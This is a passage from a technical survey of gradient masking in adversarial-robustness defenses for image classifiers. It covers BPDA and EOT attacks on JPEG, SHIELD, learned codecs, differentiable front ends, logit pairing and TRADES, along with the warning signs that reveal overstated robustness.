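⌊x⌉ₐₚₚᵣₒₓ = ⌊x⌉ + (x − ⌊x⌉)³

The cubic approximation differs from true rounding by at most 0.125, and its slope is 3(x − ⌊x⌉)². Dividing the coefficient of 37.4 by 16 gives 2.34, which true rounding turns into 2 and the approximation turns into 2.04, with a slope of 0.34. The slope rises to 0.75 halfway between two whole numbers, so the attack gives more weight to coefficients that are close to changing their rounded value.

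This function still jumps by 0.75 at each halfway point, and its average slope between jumps is only a quarter of the true trend. The slope is also zero at whole numbers. If the defender's input has already gone through JPEG at the same quality, nearly all of its coefficients start at whole numbers, so the attack needs a random starting point to get a useful gradient.

Other researchers have approximated rounding differently, often for purposes other than attacks. *JPEG Inspired Deep Learning* (2024) describes replacing rounding with random noise as wide as one quantization step, which gives a slope of 1. *Invertible Image Signal Processing* (2021) uses a Fourier series. Adding terms makes the approximation closer but slower to compute. It also makes the slope swing between positive and negative where the rounding function is flat, so a more accurate output can come with a worse gradient.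 BPDA avoids this trade-off by using the real layer for the output and choosing the stand-in only for its gradient.

*MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) rounds exactly in the forward pass, uses a slope of 1 for rounding in the backward pass, and differentiates the other JPEG steps normally. All pixels then had a nonzero gradient, compared with none for ordinary JPEG. Without chroma subsampling or clipping, the linear steps before and after rounding cancel out, so the method gives the same gradient as using the identity for the whole codec.

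*Differentiable JPEG* (Reich, Debnath and colleagues, 2024) improved the forward approximation. It reports that earlier versions left out some of the codec's rounding and clipping, which matters most at low quality. At quality 10, for example, the scaling formula gives a step of 495 for the highest brightness frequency, but a standard encoder limits it to 255. Modelling these details brought the output closer to the real codec's by 3.47 decibels on average and by up to 9.51 at strong compression. These gains correspond to about a half and a ninth of the earlier mean squared error.

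### Attacking several qualities at once

Shin and Song tested their attack on 1,000 ImageNet images and used the real codec for the final check. They aimed for one particular wrong label out of 1,000 classes, with ten gradient steps and a limit of 7/255. The table gives the share of images on which the attack succeeded.

| Attack computed on | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
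| Network without JPEG | 99.2% | 9.6% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Quality 25 only | 1.3% | 3.3% | 14.2% | 64.5% |
| All four versions | 97.2% | 90.5% | 84.2% | 69.1% |

Shin and Song describe the improvement at quality 25 as 691-fold, but the 0.1% baseline represents a single image, so the absolute rates are more informative. Untargeted attacks were also much stronger when they accounted for compression. At a limit of 3/255, they reduced accuracy at quality 25 to 44.2% when they ignored compression and to 10.6% when they used all four versions.

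The attack on quality 25 alone worked poorly at other qualities because the rounding step changes with quality. In standard software, the lowest-frequency step of 16 becomes 40, 20, 13 or 6 at qualities 20, 40, 60 and 80, so the coefficient of 37.4 decodes to 40, 40, 39 or 36. Raising the coefficient by 8 changes only the value at quality 80, to 48. Raising it by 24, which takes three grey levels of brightening, changes all four, to 80, 60, 65 and 60.

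To find changes that work at every quality, Shin and Song combined the gradients from all four versions, giving more weight to versions with a lower loss. Against a defense that picks its quality at random, an attacker can use expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over the defense's random choices:

∇ₓ E[L(f(t(x)), y)] ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(f(tᵢ(x)), y)

Each tᵢ is one random draw of the transformation, such as JPEG at a particular quality. With real JPEG, the attacker also needs a stand-in for the rounding, because rounding makes the gradient zero at every quality.

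*Stochastic Security* (2020) gives a combined version that uses the identity as the stand-in. The attacker runs the real random preprocessor many times, averages the classifier's outputs, and computes the loss on that average. The attacker then takes the gradient at each preprocessed image, passes it back to the original image unchanged, and averages the gradients over all the draws.

Combining BPDA with averaging over random choices made a large difference against ME-Net, a defense that randomly drops pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. ME-Net's designers had used BPDA with the identity but had not averaged over the random choices at each step. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 40 random masks. Their attack reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained ME-Net to below what the same architecture reaches with adversarial training alone, which is over 40%.

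### Breaking the input-transformation defenses

Besides JPEG and bit-depth reduction, Guo and colleagues tested three transformations: cropping and rescaling; total variance minimization, which drops random pixels and fills them in smoothly; and image quilting, which rebuilds the picture from patches of clean images. Athalye and colleagues attacked JPEG and bit-depth reduction using BPDA with the identity, cropping and rescaling using EOT, and total variance minimization and quilting using both methods.

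Guo and colleagues' strongest defenses had kept more than 60% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues reduced the strongest one's accuracy to 0% on 1,000 random ImageNet images, and the model gave every image the wrong label they had chosen for it.

Their paper gives two values for the size of the change. The text reports a root-mean-square change of 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale (about 13 grey levels), while the table of results lists 0.005 (about 1.3 grey levels). The table is almost certainly right, because the text also gives the change as 0.01 by Guo and colleagues' measure, which divides the length of the change by the length of the image. A root-mean-square change of 0.05 would then require the pixels to have a root-mean-square value of 5, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 1. A change of 0.005 requires a value of 0.5, which is ordinary for a photograph.

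Athalye and colleagues give no separate figure for JPEG, but two later studies do. *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) ran BPDA on 100 images. After 50 rounds, accuracy was below 5%, and over 90% of the images received the attacker's chosen label. The attack allowed a root-mean-square change of 0.05, a figure apparently taken from Athalye and colleagues' text, but about ten times the limit in their own attack. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) used the tighter per-pixel limits common on ImageNet. Its 400-step PGD attack through a differentiable JPEG reduced accuracy from 71.02% on unaltered images to 1.44% at 2/255 and 0.26% at 4/255. JPEG alone therefore gives an ordinary network almost no robustness, even at very small limits.

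### Breaking SHIELD

*The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (Cornelius, Das and colleagues, 2019) used Shin and Song's differentiable JPEG to attack SHIELD, the defense with random JPEG qualities and four voting networks. Five of the six researchers had helped design SHIELD.

The vote isn't differentiable either, so they replaced it with an average of the networks' logits. They also averaged over the four qualities that SHIELD uses:

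z̄(x) = (1/16) Σ_M Σ_q f_M(JPEG(x, q))

Here M runs over the four networks and q over the JPEG qualities 20, 40, 60 and 80. The real defense mixes qualities within one image, but the attack compresses the whole image with one quality at a time. The attack ran 20 steps of PGD on 1,000 ImageNet images with a perturbation limit of 16/255, targeting the label to which the model assigned the lowest probability.

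| What the attacker knows | Accuracy | Attacker's label |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 63.3% | – |
| The architecture only | 38.1% | 0% |
| The architecture and the defense, but no weights | 21.4% | 0% |
| Everything except the random draws | 1.7% | 64.3% |

In the third row, the attacker trained four substitute networks on compressed images and attacked those. An attacker who knew the defense and the weights of just one of the four real networks reduced accuracy to 20.3% on average.

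The limit here is four times the ε = 4 used in the original SHIELD results quoted earlier, so the 1.7% doesn't measure how well the defense works at ε = 4. The comparison within the table is fairer because the limit stays the same. Against an attacker who knew the whole defense, the model lost most of the accuracy it had kept against one who ignored compression.

SHIELD's four networks started from the same pretrained weights. When Cornelius and colleagues trained them from scratch, the full-knowledge attack produced the attacker's chosen label on 48.9% of images instead of 64.3%. Retraining barely reduced the total number of errors, though, and accuracy was still only 2.2%.

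Cornelius and colleagues also found a flaw in the original evaluation of SHIELD. Its code cropped each image to its centre before classifying it, and the original attacks didn't take this into account. Further experiments showed that cropping had contributed significantly to the reported robustness. They turned cropping off for their own tests.

### A stand-in for thermometer encoding

The identity can't replace thermometer encoding, because the output is a whole row of numbers for each pixel value. For l levels, entry k of the row is 1 if the pixel value x is greater than k/l. Athalye and colleagues used this stand-in for each entry:

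sₖ(x) = min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

For the earlier example of 0.66 with ten levels, the stand-in gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16 and 0.06, followed by four zeros. Its slope is 1 for the first six entries and 0 for the rest, so the pixel's gradient is the sum of the network's gradients for the first six entries. (The paper says that rounding the stand-in down gives the real encoding, but the values have to be rounded up.)

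The defense's designers had tested it with their own attack, which searches over the discrete encodings. The table compares the results on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 0.031.

| Network | Designers' attack | BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| With adversarial training | 80% | 30% |

In the designers' own tests, the direct attack left the defended network with 80% accuracy, but adversarial examples computed on an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced it to 67%. The direct attack must therefore have missed some adversarial examples.

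### Preprocessors that change the image a lot

Qiu and colleagues argued that a defender could defeat BPDA by violating the condition that the preprocessing step's output is close to its input. Their best defense applies a version of JPEG with a quantization table adapted to neural networks, then divides the image into a grid, randomly stretches or compresses the cells, and drops any pixels that no longer fit. The root-mean-square difference between input and output was 0.194, compared with 0.041 for SHIELD, but the network still classified 95 of 100 unattacked images correctly.

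The identity approximates this defense poorly because the distortion moves pixels. If a pixel moves ten places to the right, the identity assigns its gradient to the pixel that was originally there. Under BPDA with the identity, averaged over 30 random draws, the defense kept 58% accuracy, and the model assigned the attacker's chosen label to only 7% of images. *FenceBox* (2020) likewise recommends image distortion over compression and added noise, but acknowledges that random, non-differentiable preprocessing remains vulnerable to BPDA combined with EOT.

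However, the identity is only a special case of BPDA. In general, BPDA needs a stand-in that closely approximates the layer, even if the layer's output is far from its input. Once the random numbers are fixed, an attacker can differentiate through the grid distortion and send each gradient back to the right pixel. Only the compression step needs a stand-in, and its output is much closer to its input.

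Qiu and colleagues tried half of this approach. They differentiated through the distortion with EOT, ignored the compression, and repeatedly tested the results on the full defense. Accuracy fell from 40% after 50 rounds to 8% after 10,000, by which point 90% of the images received the attacker's label. They called this attack impractical because it took nearly 20 hours, and showed that repeating the compression step three times kept the attack's success rate below 50% even after 10,000 rounds.

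A slow attack still proves that adversarial examples exist. Athalye and colleagues reject limits on the attacker's computing time because making adversarial examples slower to find doesn't make a classifier more robust. Repeated compression doesn't rule out a better attack either. Qiu and colleagues left an attack that accounts for both steps to future work. Their attack on the tripled version didn't account for part of the defense, so the result is an upper bound on robustness.

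### Learned compression

Newer compression methods use neural networks for both encoding and decoding. Some train the decoder only to reproduce the original image closely. Others also train it for realism, so it fills in lost detail with plausible texture, such as leaves on a tree. Räber and colleagues tested both kinds as defenses for ImageNet classifiers.

The table gives accuracy for a ResNet-50 at a limit of 4/255. Hyperprior is a learned codec without realism training, and CRDR is one with adjustable realism. The trained stand-in is a separate network that imitates the codec's output. For JPEG, "through the codec" means through Shin and Song's approximation.

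| Attack | Hyperprior | JPEG | CRDR, low realism | CRDR, high realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7% | 70.3% | 46.0% | 61.7% |
| On the classifier alone | 48.8% | 65.7% | 44.9% | 59.8% |
| Through the codec, 10 steps | 78.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 35.9% |
| Identity stand-in, 10 steps | 10.9% | 18.7% | 39.4% | 56.4% |
| Trained stand-in, 100 steps | 1.0% | 5.2% | 29.0% | 47.6% |
| Through the codec, 400 steps | 78.9% | 0.3% | 7.7% | 19.2% |

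Hyperprior looked almost perfectly robust when Räber and colleagues attacked it through its own gradient. As a control, they replaced that gradient with random noise and repeated the 400-step attack. Accuracy was 79.2%, compared with 78.9% with the real gradient, so the real gradient was no more useful than noise. Attacking with the trained stand-in then reduced accuracy to 1.0%, which confirmed that the robustness was false.

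The trained stand-in also beat the identity on every codec where the table compares them, but it had ten times as many steps, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the stand-in itself.

For CRDR, by contrast, its own gradient worked much better than either stand-in, even with a tenth as many steps as the trained stand-in used. Räber and colleagues concluded that realism provides inherent robustness that masking doesn't explain. They also found that the loss surface was about equally irregular at low and high realism.

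The evidence supports the smaller claim that high realism made the attack harder, even allowing for the difference in accuracy on unaltered images. After 400 steps, the high-realism version kept 31% of its original accuracy and the low-realism version kept 17%. But the high-realism version's accuracy depended heavily on the number of steps, falling at 8/255 from 24.4% after 10 steps to 7.5% after 200 and 6.5% after 400. Its real robust accuracy is therefore at most about 19% at 4/255 and 6.5% at 8/255.

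Räber and colleagues also argue that accuracy near zero at larger limits makes the accuracy at smaller limits more likely to be genuine. The error-correcting-code defense is a counterexample, since its accuracy on digits also approached zero at large limits. There is also direct evidence of some masking in CRDR, because computing the gradient at a lower realism setting than the defense used reduced accuracy at 8/255 from 23.9% to 21.2%.

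Running a codec repeatedly can add masking without adding robustness. With 50 rounds of JPEG, accuracy at 8/255 was 67.9% when the attack differentiated through all 50 rounds, but only 7.1% when it differentiated through one. Accuracy with a single round of JPEG was similar, at 5.5%.

The cubic approximation would explain this. In the running example, the first round has a slope of 0.34 and leaves the coefficient 0.04 from a whole number. The second round has a slope of 0.004, and the third about 10⁻⁸. The product of the three slopes is about 10⁻¹¹, and further rounds soon make it indistinguishable from numerical error. An attacker can avoid the problem by using one round as a stand-in for all 50, since repeated JPEG at the same quality changes the image little after the first round.

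A trained stand-in can fail too. Räber and colleagues trained one for a defense that cleans images with a diffusion model, which adds noise and then gradually removes it. Attacking through the stand-in at 8/255 left accuracy at 69%, compared with 68% without an attack. They suggest that the stand-in couldn't reproduce the large random differences between the defense's outputs. Against a less compute-intensive version with nine diffusion steps, they could compute the gradient through the whole defense and average it over random draws. Of 64 images that this version had classified correctly before the attack, it classified only 28% correctly on average during the second half of a 100-step attack. So a failed BPDA attack may only mean that the stand-in was poor.

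Räber and colleagues also added CRDR to eleven of the best adversarially trained ImageNet networks, and it reduced accuracy under attack for all of them. The strongest network's accuracy at 4/255 fell from 70.7% to 66.8%, so any protection CRDR gives an ordinary network did not add to the protection from adversarial training.

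## Masking in networks whose gradients look normal

The masking described so far came from identifiable operations, such as a rounding step, an activation function with jumps, or an output layer that ran out of numerical precision. Boytsov and colleagues produced masking just as strong using only ordinary differentiable layers. Some training methods have the same effect on standard networks without adding any layers.

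### A differentiable front end

Boytsov and colleagues took a trained classifier, the backbone, and put a convolutional network in front of it. This front end resembles a denoising network. A skip connection adds the original image to the output of the convolutional layers, so the backbone receives

f(x) = x + r(x)

where r(x) is a correction computed by those layers. They kept the backbone's weights fixed and trained for about one epoch, or one pass through the training images, at a small learning rate. The correction stays small, and accuracy on unaltered images barely changes.

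The test used a ResNet-18 and 500 CIFAR-10 images, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The network classified 91% of the unaltered images correctly, with or without the front end. A 50-step PGD attack reduced accuracy to 0% without the front end, but only to 88% with it. The gradient attacks in AutoAttack, a standard package for testing robustness, reduced accuracy with the front end to 75%.

Square, the gradient-free attack in the same package, reduced accuracy to 1%, and BPDA, with the identity replacing the front end on the backward pass, reduced it to 0%, so the front end had provided almost no protection. BPDA took 10 steps, while the PGD attack had used 50.

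The same recipe worked every time on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and with several architectures. On ImageNet, a vision transformer with a front end had 79% accuracy under PGD at a perturbation limit of 4/255, but 0% under BPDA.

Boytsov and colleagues looked for a numerical fault by recording the gradients during PGD attacks on a ResNet-152 with and without a front end. No gradient was infinite or invalid. In both versions, 10% to 30% of the entries were below 0.01 in absolute value, so the front end had not produced an unusual share of tiny values. The versions differed only in the tails of the distribution, where the front-end version's values were one or two orders of magnitude more extreme.

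This trace makes underflow an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show the gradient's direction, and entries of normal size can still have the wrong signs.

### Ensembles that also resist gradient-free attacks

Any evaluation that included Square would have exposed the single network's weakness. Boytsov and colleagues then combined three networks at random each time the classifier ran, so the same image could get different scores on two consecutive queries. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy for versions built from ResNet-18. The fourth column gives accuracy under a PGD attack that estimates the gradient from differences in the output.

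| Classifier | PGD | Square | PGD, estimated gradient | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0% | 1% | 3% | – |
| One network with front end | 88% | 1% | 5% | 0% |
| Random ensemble | 2% | 76% | 66% | – |
| Random ensemble with front ends | 89% | 74% | 64% | 3% |

Square tries random changes and keeps those that raise the loss. Against a random ensemble, the loss may rise between two queries only because they used different mixtures of networks, which makes Square unreliable. PGD still breaks the plain ensemble because the three networks share an architecture and the same perturbation tends to fool all of them. Adding front ends also masks the gradient, so both kinds of attack fail.

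Adding a front end to either classifier barely changes the results in the two gradient-free columns. This is good evidence that the front end leaves the adversarial examples in place and only makes them harder to find with gradient-based attacks.

Adversarially trained backbones made the overestimate larger. With backbones trained at a limit of 2/255, the random ensemble kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. When Boytsov and colleagues computed the attack without the front ends and transferred the images to the full ensemble, accuracy was 18.2%. The best AutoAttack result they list from a public CIFAR-10 leaderboard is 71.1%, well below the ensemble's apparent 90.8%.

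With backbones trained at 8/255, accuracy was 80.2% under AutoAttack and 45.2% under the transfer attack. Those backbones probably have some real robustness, but the front ends make it look nearly twice as large.

AutoAttack can still work when randomness is the only obstacle. As a control, Boytsov and colleagues built random ensembles of three adversarially trained networks with different architectures and no front ends. For the ensemble trained at 2/255, accuracy was 64% under ordinary PGD but 29% under AutoAttack, close to the 30% average for the three networks attacked separately. AutoAttack's version for random defenses uses EOT, which averages out the noise from the random choice of network but can't help if each network's own gradient is misleading.

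### What the front end might be doing

Boytsov and colleagues identify the front end as the cause of the masking but do not explain how it misdirects the attack. They find the masking striking because the front end contains skip connections and batch normalization, which normally help gradients pass through deep networks.

One possible explanation starts from the chain rule. The input gradient of the combined network is

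∇ₓL = (I + J)ᵀ ∇_z L, evaluated at z = x + r(x)

where I is the identity matrix and J contains the slopes of the correction r. A correction can be small everywhere and still have steep slopes. Suppose the front end adds 0.5 sin(8x) grey levels to a pixel of value x. This never changes the pixel by more than half a grey level, but the slope of the front end's output, 1 + 4 cos(8x), varies between −3 and 5. It is negative for about 42% of pixel values, and at those values the attack moves the pixel the wrong way.

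Over 8 grey levels, the same correction can add or remove at most one level, so the average slope is between 0.875 and 1.125. The identity would then be an excellent approximation, which is consistent with the success of BPDA. In a real front end, each output pixel also depends on neighbouring pixels, so steep slopes could mix errors from many pixels into every gradient entry. Steep slopes would also be consistent with the extreme values in the gradient trace.

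This is only a conjecture, and it doesn't explain why so little training is enough or why the effect appeared every time. The training objective may be part of the reason. The paper's appendix describes the traced front-end model as adversarially trained, meaning it learned from images produced by attacking the model itself. A front end that barely changes the image can't remove much of a perturbation, and the frozen backbone can't learn to resist perturbations, so the easiest way to lower the training loss is to make the attack less effective.

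### Training against a one-step attack

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* had described this incentive in 2017. Adversarial training is much cheaper with a one-step attack, which moves every pixel by the full limit in a single gradient step. The training loss on the resulting image, L(x₁), can be low for two quite different reasons:

- The network is robust, so L(x₁) ≈ max L(x′) ≈ 0, where the maximum is over all allowed images x′.
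- The attack is weak, so L(x₁) is far below max L(x′).

Training can't distinguish the two, because it only computes L(x₁).

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* tested an ImageNet classifier that other researchers had trained on one-step attacks with per-pixel limits up to 16/256. The classifier labeled 73.4% of images correctly under the one-step attack, but only 35.2% when the attack first moved every pixel by half the limit in a random direction and then used the other half for a gradient step. The original test had therefore overstated robustness by at least 38 percentage points.

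An attack with two gradient steps left 41.7% accuracy. Replacing the first step with a random one made the attack stronger, even though random steps normally do little. On the same architecture without adversarial training, two gradient steps worked better than a random step followed by a gradient step, as expected.

The gradient was larger than the ordinary network's, with an average length of 0.17 compared with 0.10. But the perturbations from one-step and multi-step attacks were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of 0.02 compared with 0.13 for the ordinary network. This fits the jagged loss surfaces that the same researchers plotted.

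Training on the modified attack did not solve the problem. A digit classifier trained this way had over 90% accuracy under that attack but only 18% under 20-step PGD.

### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training often works for many epochs and then fails abruptly, a problem known as catastrophic overfitting. According to *SORA* (2026), accuracy under multi-step attacks falls to 0% within a few epochs, while accuracy under the one-step attack rises rapidly.

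*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) records the process in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The table compares two versions of the network saved only 100 training batches apart.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under 10-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine similarity of the one-step and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

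After the collapse, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86%, but 10-step PGD broke the network. A researcher who monitored training with the shorter attack would have seen an improvement.

Pan also tested whether this change raises the training loss enough for training to reverse it. Networks of this kind usually come with a running average of their recent weights, and this average stayed robust throughout the collapse. Moving gradually from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5%, but removed 69% to 77% of the accuracy under PGD. Because the loss differs so little, minimizing it does almost nothing to move the network back to the robust weights.

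Pan suggests that large logit margins could flatten the loss and stall short attacks, but saturation alone doesn't stop PGD. The drop in cosine similarity suggests instead that the loss surface changed shape.

### Logit pairing and label smoothing

A stronger training attack doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to mask. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) proposed adding a penalty to adversarial training for any difference between the logits of an image x and its adversarial version x′:

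λ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖²

The penalty is small if the network resists the perturbation. It is also small if the attack fails to find a damaging x′.

Adversarial logit pairing had a claimed accuracy of 27.9% on ImageNet under targeted attacks with perturbations limited to 16/255, compared with 1.5% for the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) describes an attack that reduced the released network's accuracy to 0.6% and produced the attacker's chosen label on 98.6% of the images. Most of the improvement in the attack required no new technique. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 in the defense's original code already lowered accuracy significantly, and the final attack used up to 1,000 steps.

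The size of the overestimate is uncertain because the designers said their 27.9% came from different, unreleased networks. The cause is clearer for the released network. Engstrom and colleagues plotted its loss and found that it was sometimes lower and bumpier near the original image than an ordinary network's. PGD needed more steps to get through this region, but it still reached a misclassification.

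Two related methods use no adversarial images in training. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of unaltered images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) found that both distort the loss surface and hinder gradient attacks without making the network robust. Finding the hidden adversarial examples took many random restarts and a systematic search over PGD's settings.

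Label smoothing, which replaces the training target of 100% for the correct class with a lower one, also discourages large differences between logits. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) examined it as a way to imitate adversarial training with less computation. If the target is 90% for the correct class and the other nine classes share the remaining 10% equally, the loss is lowest at a logit margin of ln 81, or about 4.4. That is far below the margins at which 32-bit arithmetic loses any part of the gradient, so masking here must have another cause.

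*Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes one way masking can occur in networks whose gradients look normal. The gradient of the logit-margin loss combines the slopes of two logits. If one logit changes much faster near the image, it dominates the gradient and the attack mostly follows it, even when following the other logit would be a better way to cause a misclassification. Both slopes and their combination are still correct. The paper names label smoothing as a major cause of the imbalance. Six of 17 defenses based on adversarial training were affected, and an attack that treats the two logits separately lowered the measured accuracy of each of the six by more than 2 percentage points.

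That overestimate is small compared with the other cases, but *Imbalanced Gradients* reports that the usual checks for obfuscated gradients don't detect it. Masking from label smoothing can be more severe. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) deliberately used it to build an adversarial training method whose apparent robustness comes largely from failed attacks.

### Masking that depends on the random seed

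TRADES is a widely used form of adversarial training that, like logit pairing, compares the network's outputs on two versions of an image. It minimises

CE(f(x), y) + β · max_δ KL( f(x), f(x + δ) )

where CE is cross-entropy, KL measures the difference between two sets of probabilities, and β sets the weight of the second term. Only the first term uses the correct label.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, repeatedly trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, changing only the random seed. The table compares two of these networks at a limit of 8/255.

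| Network | No attack | 10-step PGD | Square | Full AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

PGD overstated the unstable network's robust accuracy by at least 18 percentage points. Researchers often use PGD accuracy to choose which network to keep, and here that would have led them to keep the worse one. The masking probably also harmed training, as it did with k-Winners-Take-All.

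Li and colleagues counted a network as unstable if its accuracy was at least 8 percentage points higher under PGD than under Square. With β = 3, a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.1, seven of ten runs were unstable. All ten were unstable with β = 1, and none were with β = 6. Smaller batches and higher learning rates made instability more common. On CIFAR-10, only one of six runs was unstable at β = 1, and none were at higher values of β. These results don't discredit every TRADES network, but they show that a good result from one seed is weak evidence about the next.

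The unstable networks had rugged loss surfaces. In the run that Li and colleagues examined most closely, the gradient of the KL term spiked in several batches just as the instability began, while the gradient of the cross-entropy term stayed fairly steady. In some epochs, the network classified attacked training images more accurately than unaltered ones. Li and colleagues concluded that the network had overfitted to the training attack and reached a point where gradient attacks cannot easily change the logits.

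Some runs recovered without intervention after a large weight update. To trigger such an update, Li and colleagues added random noise to the images in ten batches whenever a measure of the attack's convergence indicated a problem. The average gap between PGD and AutoAttack fell from 14.7 to 4.5 percentage points, about the same as in regular networks.

### A correct gradient and a useful gradient

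A gradient is correct at an image if it gives the rate at which the loss changes for a small enough move. An attack needs something more, because its steps have a definite length. Suppose that along the attack's direction, the loss changes over a distance d by

gd − ½cd²

where g is the slope at the starting point and c is the curvature. The loss peaks at d = g/c and is back to its starting value at d = 2g/c. A step of 2/255 on a 0-to-1 scale therefore lowers the loss if c is more than 255 times g, although g is exactly right. Much smaller steps would raise the loss, but they would then stop at the nearby peak, even if a misclassified image lay further away.

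A wrong gradient can also be more useful to an attacker than the correct one. The correct slope for JPEG compression is zero, which is useless to an attacker. BPDA uses a slope of 1 instead, which is wrong at nearly every point but often leads to an adversarial example.

When underflow has destroyed part of the gradient, a numerically stable loss or higher precision can restore the correct value. When the loss surface is rugged, 64-bit arithmetic would only compute the same misleading slope more precisely, so the attacker has to get the direction from another source, such as differences in output between inputs that are farther apart, another network, or the same network with the front end bypassed.

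Whether a gradient is useful also depends on the attack. The number of PGD steps does not change the released logit-pairing network's gradient at any given image, but a 1,000-step attack found adversarial examples that a 20-step attack missed.

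## Warning signs in attack results

Some attack results are impossible, or at least very unlikely, if the attack is working properly. Athalye and colleagues list five that suggest a masked gradient, and caution that the list may not cover every case. Readers can often check for these signs in a published table without running code. The signs show only that an attack missed adversarial examples. Masking is a common reason, but mistakes in the attack can produce the same results.

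### One-step attacks that beat iterative attacks

An iterative attack recomputes the gradient after every small move, so it should do at least as well as a one-step attack. If it does worse, it is probably stuck at a local optimum.

The ImageNet classifier tested in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* showed a similar sign, since a random step followed by one gradient step fooled it more often than two gradient steps did.

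A one-step attack can also beat an iterative attack because the iterative attack is badly configured. Ten steps of 0.5/255 move a pixel by at most 5/255, so if the limit is 8/255, a one-step attack that uses the full limit could win even on a classifier with no masking. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss on one image after each step, and trying a smaller step size if the loss doesn't mostly improve. For the comparison to indicate masking, both attacks also have to use the gradient of the classifier under test. One step did more damage to SHIELD than repeated steps, but those attacks used the gradient of an undefended network.

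A defense can also lack this sign without being robust. One defense trained several networks to disagree about the wrong classes, and its designers reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 0.01. One-step attacks did worse than iterative ones, as they should. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the iterative attacks ran for only ten steps, each a tenth of the limit. Starting from the original image, a pixel could reach the limit only if all ten steps went the same way. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy to 26%, and running 250 steps lowered it to 10%. Repeating the attack and adding a different one brought it to 0%. Tramèr and colleagues saw nothing in the training method that would encourage masking, so the original attacks were probably just too short.

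Evaluators can see this sign only if they run both a single-step and an iterative attack. Dhillon and colleagues tested stochastic activation pruning, a defense that randomly switches off units in each layer, with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues then ran an iterative attack that averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each step, and reduced the defense's accuracy to 0% at a perturbation limit of 0.031.

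### Gradient-free and transfer attacks that beat gradient attacks

An attacker who knows the weights can also run any attack that doesn't need them, so the best white-box attack is at least as strong as the best black-box attack. If a gradient-free or transfer attack beats a gradient attack, the gradient attack has missed adversarial examples.

This sign revealed the masking in thermometer encoding, where a transfer attack beat the gradient-based attack, and in the single networks with front ends, where the gradient-free Square attack did. It also appeared with Hyperprior, the learned codec that Räber and colleagues tested as a defense. With perturbations limited to 8/255, attacking through the codec's gradient left 79% accuracy, but attacking the classifier alone and transferring the images to the defended model left 27%.

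Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing attacks image by image, because averages can hide the sign. Suppose PGD breaks 60 of 100 images and a gradient-free attack breaks 50. The averages look normal. But if 15 of those 50 images survived PGD, the gradient attack missed at least 15 adversarial examples. The evaluator should then report the accuracy that remains after all the attacks together:

combined accuracy = (1/n) Σₓ minₐ cₐ(x)

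Here cₐ(x) is 1 if the classifier still classifies image x correctly under attack a, and 0 otherwise. The combined accuracy in this example is 25%, whereas the strongest single attack leaves an accuracy of 40%.

A gradient-free attack could easily beat PGD on an unmasked network if the PGD code omits the sign step, even if ordinary PGD would work well. Without that step, PGD with cross-entropy barely moves on confident images, where the gradient can be as small as 10⁻⁵. Tramèr and colleagues examined a defense whose designers had written their own PGD code this way. At a perturbation limit of 0.1, the attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% of the time with the logit-margin loss.

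Randomness can hide gradient masking from gradient-free attacks, because most of them do badly when the same image gets different scores on different queries. ME-Net reports that its defense, which randomly drops pixels, resisted two gradient-free attacks. But an attack that averaged the gradient over the defense's random choices reduced accuracy from 35% to 15% for the ordinarily trained version, and from 50% to 32% for the adversarially trained one. The random ensembles with front ends also resisted both PGD and Square.

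### Random sampling that finds missed errors

If random changes within the limit cause errors, those errors fill a noticeable share of the allowed space, so a gradient attack should find them too. If a share p of the space causes errors, N independent random samples include at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Athalye and colleagues suggest at least 100,000 samples, which gives a 95% chance of finding an error when p is 0.00003. Carlini and colleagues recommend a few hundred thousand samples on each of about a hundred images. The search starts far from the original image and, after each success, continues only at smaller distances.

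Tramèr and colleagues used random sampling to attack a defense that scores each class with a generative model, which learns how images of that class arise. Running PGD for more steps had not strengthened the attack, but a few thousand random trials reduced accuracy on handwritten digits to below 50%.

They then found that the sign was misleading. The defense is randomized and misclassified even an unaltered image 5% to 10% of the time. At a 5% error rate, fourteen tries on the same unaltered image are more likely than not to produce at least one error. The random search had succeeded because of this variation, not because the perturbations were harmful. Evaluators of a randomized classifier therefore need to compare its error rate on the changed image with its error rate on the original.

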